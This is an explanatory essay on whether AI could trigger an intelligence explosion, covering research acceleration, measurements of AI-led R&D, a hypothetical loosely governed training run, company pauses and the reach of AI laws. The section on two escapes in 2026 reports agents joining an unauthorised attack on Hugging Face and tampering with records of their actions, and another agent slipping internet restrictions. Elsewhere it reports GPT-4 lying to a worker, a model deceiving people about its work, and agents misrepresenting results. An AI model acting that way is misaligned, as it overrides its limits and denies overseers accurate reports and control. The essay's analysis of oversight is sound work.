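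*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three spent on design and analysis and seven on tests in animals and people. If AI did the design and analysis instantly, the drug would still take seven years.

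But AI could improve the results of those seven years. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If better predictions raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs. Medicine could then advance much faster, even if each drug still took almost as long to arrive.

Stored results can also replace some experiments. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods do. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over some fifty years. An AI in a data centre might make several discoveries of this kind at once by analysing data that people have already collected. Where nobody has collected the data, it would have to wait for someone to do the experiments.

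### Can text alone move people?

A system could become superhuman at research and still be harmless if it had no influence outside the data centre. The most direct evidence about its influence on people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026). The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

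In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it. The software assigned the partner at random and didn't reveal whether it was human. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the participant rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

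The human debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In most groups of human persuaders, the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
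| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but too little to rule out chance. No human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

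The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slowing it down also cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants mostly couldn't tell when claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

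In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI can influence what people do with real money, though only in very small amounts.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable human effect or effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. An engineer with reason to distrust a model would probably be harder to persuade to give it internet access, but the study didn't test this. But the study used ordinary commercial models, and a model in use at a company could talk to staff every day.

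The study also helps us judge Reed's argument. Persuasion in a chat window is entirely text, so it is the kind of task he expects language models to do well. But measuring it took thousands of real people. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use conversations labelled by how persuasive they were to train more persuasive models. A sealed data centre wouldn't have those labels, so automated researchers there might struggle to make models much more persuasive.

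### Networks, money and hired people

An AI without a body could also act through computers that control machines. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and probably wrecked about a thousand of them. People wrote it, and someone probably had to carry it into the plant because the control system wasn't connected to the internet.

An AI could buy almost anything else with money it stole or earned. In 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and requested transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. The banks stopped most of the transfers, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where accomplices laundered much of it through casinos. An AI without a body could break into the computers and request the transfers, but it would still need accomplices or some digital way to hide the money.

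An AI without a body could find human helpers online. In a 2023 test that OpenAI described in its report on GPT-4, the model persuaded a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A human researcher helped GPT-4 with the test, but the worker never had to meet the customer. Many businesses now take orders without meeting the customer, including companies that do laboratory work for a fee.

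An AI with network access and money can get people to do physical work for it, so lacking a body limits it much less than it might seem. That work would still happen at human speed and with human mistakes. Arranging it also gives others a chance to notice, since banks check identities and suppliers ask questions, and administrators can cut the AI's connection. A system with no outside connection could influence only the people who read its output.

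### Three kinds of explosion

In their 2025 paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought sort explosions by what the AI improves. Each larger kind includes the improvements of the smaller ones and needs more from the physical world.

| Kind of explosion | What AI improves | What it needs from the physical world |
| --- | --- | --- |
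| Software | Algorithms, data and code | Electricity, cooling and repairs for existing data centres |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Factories that can make and test each new design |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips made | New factories, power stations and raw materials, with workers or robots to build and run them |

Automated engineers could design a new chip and simulate it on existing computers. A factory would then need at least about three months to make the chips, and the company would have to install them before they sped anything up. Developing a better manufacturing process would take longer, because engineers have to test it on real materials.

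A full-stack explosion doesn't strictly require robots, because AI could direct human builders and technicians. But trained people are limited in number and work at ordinary speed, so growth would probably depend on robots eventually. The three Forethought researchers expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, and a full-stack explosion to spread it over many countries and industries.

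One kind could also lead to another. Situational Awareness predicts that superintelligent AI researchers would soon solve robotics, make dramatic advances in other sciences within years, and set off an industrial explosion. Reed disagrees about how easily skill in AI research would carry over to other fields. But even Situational Awareness, an optimistic forecast, expects the advances in other sciences to take years, compared with a year or less for the jump in AI software.

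### What would come first?

A software explosion would probably improve programming and AI engineering first, because automated researchers could test their work within minutes or days. Mathematics would also advance early, as would the ability to find flaws in software, since a company can run copies of widely used programs in its own data centre and check automatically whether an attack works. Attacking live networks is harder, because people defend them and an attacker doesn't know exactly how they are set up.

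AI is already good at persuading people by text, but it would probably stop improving without new conversations to learn from. Computational biology could advance quickly wherever good data exist. Robotics would probably improve unevenly. Developers can train a robot to walk in simulation and transfer the skill to a real one, but fabrics, food and crowded homes are much harder to simulate.

Business strategy, politics and drug development would lag furthest behind. In some of these fields, a system might give better advice than any expert simply because it knows more and makes fewer mistakes. But to become reliably superhuman, it would need to see how its decisions turned out, which could take years.

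An AI with this mixture of abilities could be dangerous long before it was good at everything. It might break into computers, pay people to help it and design its own successor, yet be unable to run a factory.

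## How close are today's systems to improving themselves unaided?

No AI system has yet designed and trained its own successor without people. But the feedback loop could sustain itself before that happens. Cunningham and colleagues, quoted by Chan and colleagues, call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. A company could meet this test with all its researchers still at work, if its progress would keep accelerating after it stopped hiring and buying chips.

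No company has tried such a freeze, so all the evidence is indirect. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains haven't yet reached the necessary level but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on the July 2026 analysis by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

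In September, Anthropic published a figure for the share of its research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the work while a researcher supervises. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) describes the method. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and identified about 15,000 research activities. A second investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. The share that Claude led was under 1 per cent in February 2026, about 1 per cent in March and 26 per cent in August, when no activity was fully autonomous.

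The ratings may overstate AI's contribution because Claude models produced them, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. Counting activities also gives a small bug fix the same weight as a decision about the next model's design.

A share like this can jump even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose AI's contribution to different activities follows a bell curve, and the whole curve rises at a constant speed. If the part above the threshold for "leads" grows from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, it will reach about 85 per cent five months later and then level off, which would look like an explosion followed by a plateau to someone watching only the share.

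OpenAI uses a different milestone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

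By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that spends all day on a mistake counts as much as one that solves a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and is a poor guide to how many researchers they could replace.

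OpenAI also used software to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Among tasks whose outcome the software could determine, success rates generally rose from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In a September essay, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

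High-level planning accounts for a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This probably understates the agents' role in planning, since planning takes fewer words than coding, but OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents have already taken over some support work. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

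### Why more AI work may not mean faster progress

Suppose researchers spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, 10 per cent reviewing it and 50 per cent on everything else. If AI did all the coding instantly, they would work about 1.7 times as fast. But if AI also produced so much code that reviewing took twice as long, they would work only about 1.4 times as fast. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

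OpenAI similarly expects its overall pace of research to lag behind its figures for agent use. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is not a reliable way to measure its effect. Respondents to a survey of AI users by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier research on the gap between perceived and real gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are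 much better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. By October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

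### Can agents do original research?

AI systems have become very good at reproducing other people's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

Reproducing a paper is easier than original research because someone else has already chosen the question and method. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also cite a case of AI systems autonomously finding better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had.

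Neither result shows that agents could run a laboratory's research unaided. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. An agent that misreports one experiment can misdirect the next ones, so people still have to check the results.

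### Two years of progress in one

Ideally, we would measure how quickly a company's models improve and how much of that improvement is due to AI. METR tried to do both at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this estimate on a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores and other evidence.

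METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have reached 1.2 times its old level without AI. Most of the benefit came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

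Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The benchmark tasks are also easy to check, and AI may improve fastest on such tasks. But METR could be underestimating the acceleration to come if AI takes over more research tasks.

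Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic considers the threshold met if two things are true:

1. Overall progress in capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
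2. The automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company still found no sustained doubling caused by AI, though thezvi says the card's estimate of the acceleration was 1.5 times or more. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

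Anthropic then warned in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

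Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He added that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training without people. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

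Even a real doubling wouldn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. Anthropic kept adding compute that year, so its record doesn't show what would have happened with a fixed number of chips. And if AI doubled the pace once but produced no further speedup, progress would be faster but no longer accelerating.

### How much faster must researchers be?

To double overall progress, AI has to make human researchers far more than twice as fast. Overall progress combines better software with more training compute. Earlier, I used growth rates of threefold a year for software and fivefold for compute, or fifteenfold together. Twice that pace would be 225-fold a year. If compute still grew only fivefold, software would have to improve 45-fold a year, about 3.5 times its old pace (ln 45 / ln 3). Cotra uses different assumptions and gets 2.5 to 3 times.

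Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, research effort grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the required speedup. Cotra rounds her range for that speedup to between 2 and 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because several months of faster progress would have used up some of the easier ideas.

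Cotra says her estimate is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. She compares the speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She argues that hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate.

The match isn't strong evidence, since METR distrusts the polls and other researchers get quite different numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would require a productivity uplift of around 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. The post's author thinks making researchers about five times as fast would be enough, and that the AI Futures model would imply about eight.

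METR's central estimate, if right, also bears on the dispute about compute. For AI to double the pace of overall progress, software would have to improve 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, that is impossible, because unlimited labour could at most double research effort. A doubling of overall progress caused by AI would therefore suggest that chips limit research less severely than in that example. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software has to improve about twice as fast, which the example just about allows.

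### METR's time horizon

Another way to judge how much research AI could do unaided is by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

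| Model | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic explains that a five-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for the work, not how long the model works. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, only one uninterrupted stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

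Models also cannot reliably complete tasks of that length. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. A standard logistic curve through those two points reaches 99 per cent at tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That is too far outside the data to take literally, but it shows how steeply the horizon falls as the required success rate rises.

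METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tests contain too few tasks that long. To locate the 50 per cent point, it needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes. If only five tasks took longer than 16 hours, completing three of them rather than two would raise a model's score from 40 to 60 per cent, so one lucky attempt can shift the estimate a lot. Even for Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

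New tasks of this length are expensive to make because METR has to measure how long people take to do them. Making a task that takes an expert a month requires at least a month of an expert's time. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

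### Months-long projects by mid-2028?

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three. The table starts with a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and runs for 27 months, to June 2028, counting 167 working hours as a month. It includes a doubling time of four months because the UK AI Security Institute found that the 80 per cent horizon doubled about every 4.2 months.

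| Doubling time | Growth by June 2028 | 50% time horizon in June 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 512-fold | About 4 years |
| 4 months | 108-fold | About 10 months |
| 7 months | 14-fold | About 6 weeks |

The forecast doesn't require the fastest trend to continue. If the 50 per cent horizon doubled every four months, it would still pass several months by mid-2028. But if the 80 per cent horizon remained about a tenth as long, as it was for Opus 4.5, it would be only about a month by then.

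The recent trend might also not last. Epoch AI dates a 40 per cent acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. If much of the improvement came from letting models work longer on each problem, it could slow once the extra computing became too expensive. A general slowdown in spending on chips would also slow progress.

Even if time horizons continue to grow, the tasks METR can score may be poor stand-ins for research. They have clear goals, while researchers might spend the first month of a project discovering that they asked the wrong question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that existing benchmarks are inadequate for forecasting automated AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

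The extrapolation could also be too cautious, since a straight trend leaves out any further acceleration caused by AI. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, forecasts horizons of around six months by early 2028 and guesses that these would let companies do research about twice as fast. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is correct, Anthropic reached that speedup more than a year before 2028, probably with much shorter horizons.

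### Forecasts with different targets

Forecasts of when AI will automate research differ by more than twenty years, largely because the forecasters are predicting different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, surveyed a panel of experts whose forecasts fall at the late end of that range.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
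| Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* | An AI that can do the work of a laboratory's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 in their scenario |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | AI that builds itself | Probably 2027 (previously by the end of 2028) |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (company goal) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI that completes research projects lasting months | Mid-2028 (extrapolation) |
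| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |

The institute's experts could be right about 2050 even if OpenAI meets its goal in 2028. Their definition covers fields such as politics and business strategy, where feedback is slow. An automated AI researcher needs only the skills used in AI research. Their date would be harder to reconcile with a very fast explosion, because a superintelligence would presumably learn most other occupations long before 2050.

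Clark and OpenAI know far more about their companies' unreleased systems than outside forecasters do, but they have a commercial interest in seeming close to success. At least one outside forecast has recently been too cautious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

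METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence that the acceleration has begun to compound is much weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up, because METR's benchmark estimate only compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it.

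## What would a loosely governed run look like, and what could stop it?

The last claim behind the fear of a yolo run is that nobody would stop it. There was some reason to doubt this in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic each halted important work of their own more than once. But agents from both companies also broke into other organisations' computers during tests. We can judge what might stop a reckless run by following one from start to finish and asking who could intervene.

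### A scenario in five stages

This scenario is invented. It begins in December 2026 at a leading American laboratory, soon after a rival has released a clearly better model.

A loosely governed run might start at a company that has promised to pay for more computing power than its revenue covers, and whose next well-tested design won't be ready until summer. A few researchers have an untested design that they think could put the company ahead by March, and the chief executive gives them most of the company's chips. A well-governed developer would have decided in advance what evidence it needs before a run of that size, and would leave the decision to people who don't gain from an early launch.

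The team skips the small-scale tests, so it has no forecast to compare the run with. It also doesn't write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to training a model as well as deploying it. A well-governed developer would ask someone outside the team to look for flaws in the argument and let reviewers refuse the run.

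During pretraining, the model only predicts text, so it has little opportunity to do harm. It has more during reinforcement learning, when it writes and runs code in a vast number of attempts. In a loosely governed run, the engineers watch the scores, but nobody checks what the model does to earn them. A well-governed developer would cut the training computers off from the internet, keep records that the model can't alter, and pause the run whenever an alert went unanswered. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives an estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity that OpenAI monitors, so a team short of chips has a reason to leave it out.

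The run succeeds in March, and that afternoon the company gives all its researchers a version of the model that refuses no request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use such "helpful-only" models internally, and that internal systems can have permissions no customer would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. A well-governed developer would let outside testers examine the model first, then widen access in steps.

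Within a week, the model is proposing its successor's design. The engineers accept most of its suggestions because their last gamble succeeded. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all later systems. A well-governed developer would study the model before using it for this work, and would have people check its proposals with help from an older model they had reason to trust.

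| Stage | What outsiders could see | Who could halt the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Chip purchases and hiring, but not the plan | The chief executive or the board |
| Launch | Nothing, unless an employee speaks out | Reviewers, if the company has given them a veto |
| Training run | An attack, if the model gets out | Engineers on duty, or the data centre's operator |
| Internal deployment | A confidential risk summary, up to three months later | Executives, or the security team if it can withdraw access |
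| Design of the next run | A much better product, months later | The same executives, now with a bigger lead to protect |

Almost everyone who could halt the run works for the company, and most of them answer to the person who ordered it. The run wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, since that depends on the returns to research effort.

### Two escapes in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test's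 scoring program worked.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A week's delay mattered little at the pace of AI progress in 2026, but in an explosion with one-week rounds, the company would have found out a generation too late.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

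On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but it happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. It also happened during training, before anyone had decided who should have access to the model.

Neither incident was an intelligence explosion or the beginning of one. No AI built a better AI in either case, and the agents in July were trying to find out about a test. But the incidents are strong evidence that containment at leading laboratories was weak. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July attack showed why it shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a walled-off computing environment). It now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models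 try to break out so that it can find the gaps first.

### What the companies stopped

Both companies responded by halting some of their work.

| Month (2026) | Company | What it halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
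| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

OpenAI's August hold was nearly the opposite of a yolo run. Help Net Security reports that the company first trained at a smaller scale to see how the model behaved and whether its safeguards worked, which is de-risking applied to safety. OpenAI also decided that staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But the September escape came only 23 days after the big run went ahead, so these preparations had not closed every gap in OpenAI's training systems.

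GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI had already trained it. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

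Cancelling the release protected customers, but a company can still use an unreleased model internally, and internal use is the most important route to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI said it hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so its September pause had presumably ended by then.

Like OpenAI in August, Anthropic has held back a run before it starts, though this one is a pretraining run. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. The aim is to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the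 delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the work isn't finished. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, six weeks of progress now equals about three months at the old pace, but the delay loses less than that because research continues in the meantime.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in its stock-market listing documents in October. The post still argues that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

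These pauses show that developers can stop expensive work even if they lose weeks to competitors. But the developers stopped after finding a problem, or at a time they chose. No company has yet had to decide whether to stop while its own AI was speeding up research every week and a rival was about to overtake it.

### Pledges to pause

Companies once promised to stop in roughly that situation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three early company policies that all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

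In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That exception covers the scenario above, in which the company gambles because it has fallen behind. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay therefore seems to go further than this policy requires, but the company could also have chosen not to delay.

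By contrast, OpenAI argued on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

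1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
4. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.
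5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause every affected run.

After a serious incident, OpenAI would also investigate the cause and publish what it found.

A company that followed this procedure would have trouble reaching the third stage of the scenario, even with an untested design. But the safeguards are weaker than they look, because all three reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, and could easily miss the same flaw. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 88 per cent of the time, but that chance is lower if they tend to miss the same flaws.

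The procedure also concentrates on reinforcement learning, which makes sense for containment because a model in pretraining can't do much. But in a yolo run, the company commits most of the money and chips during pretraining, so it has a strong financial reason to continue by the time reinforcement learning starts.

OpenAI's commitments under the law are narrower. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

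### Do the laws reach a model that never leaves the company?

Most laws about products apply when a company sells something. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of AI rules from 2025 and found three weaknesses. It's often unclear whether the rules cover internal use, they assume that a system stays the same between assessments, and regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

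| Restraint | A model still in training | A model in internal use only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Partly | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly not | Yes, once use is "extensive" |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mostly not | Yes, once use is "extensive" |
| White House accord | Depends on each company's controls | Depends on each company's controls |
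| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No firm duty to pause | Partly, through risk reports |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Yes, for reinforcement learning | Yes, through separate safety reviews |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest on paper. It applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper think this probably includes internal deployment. The Act exempts scientific research, but they argue that a company using AI to speed up development of its own commercial models shouldn't qualify. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to assess risks across a model's "entire lifecycle", including development.

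However, it only applies to models that the Act already covers, so it is unclear whether it applies to a model that nobody has used yet. Companies also only have to send detailed reports for models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, European regulators would mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

Nearly identical laws in California and New York require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively" or requires a review before a training run begins.

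New York makes large developers register, so the state at least knows whom to ask. California protects employees who report dangers if their job is to manage those risks, but New York's law has no such protection. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

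These intervals suit today's pace of AI development much better than the pace of an explosion. If a generation takes three months, a quarterly summary arrives about once per generation. If it takes a week, about 13 generations pass between summaries, and two can pass before California's deadline for reporting an incident. The summaries also omit the underlying test results, so regulators can't check a company's claims.

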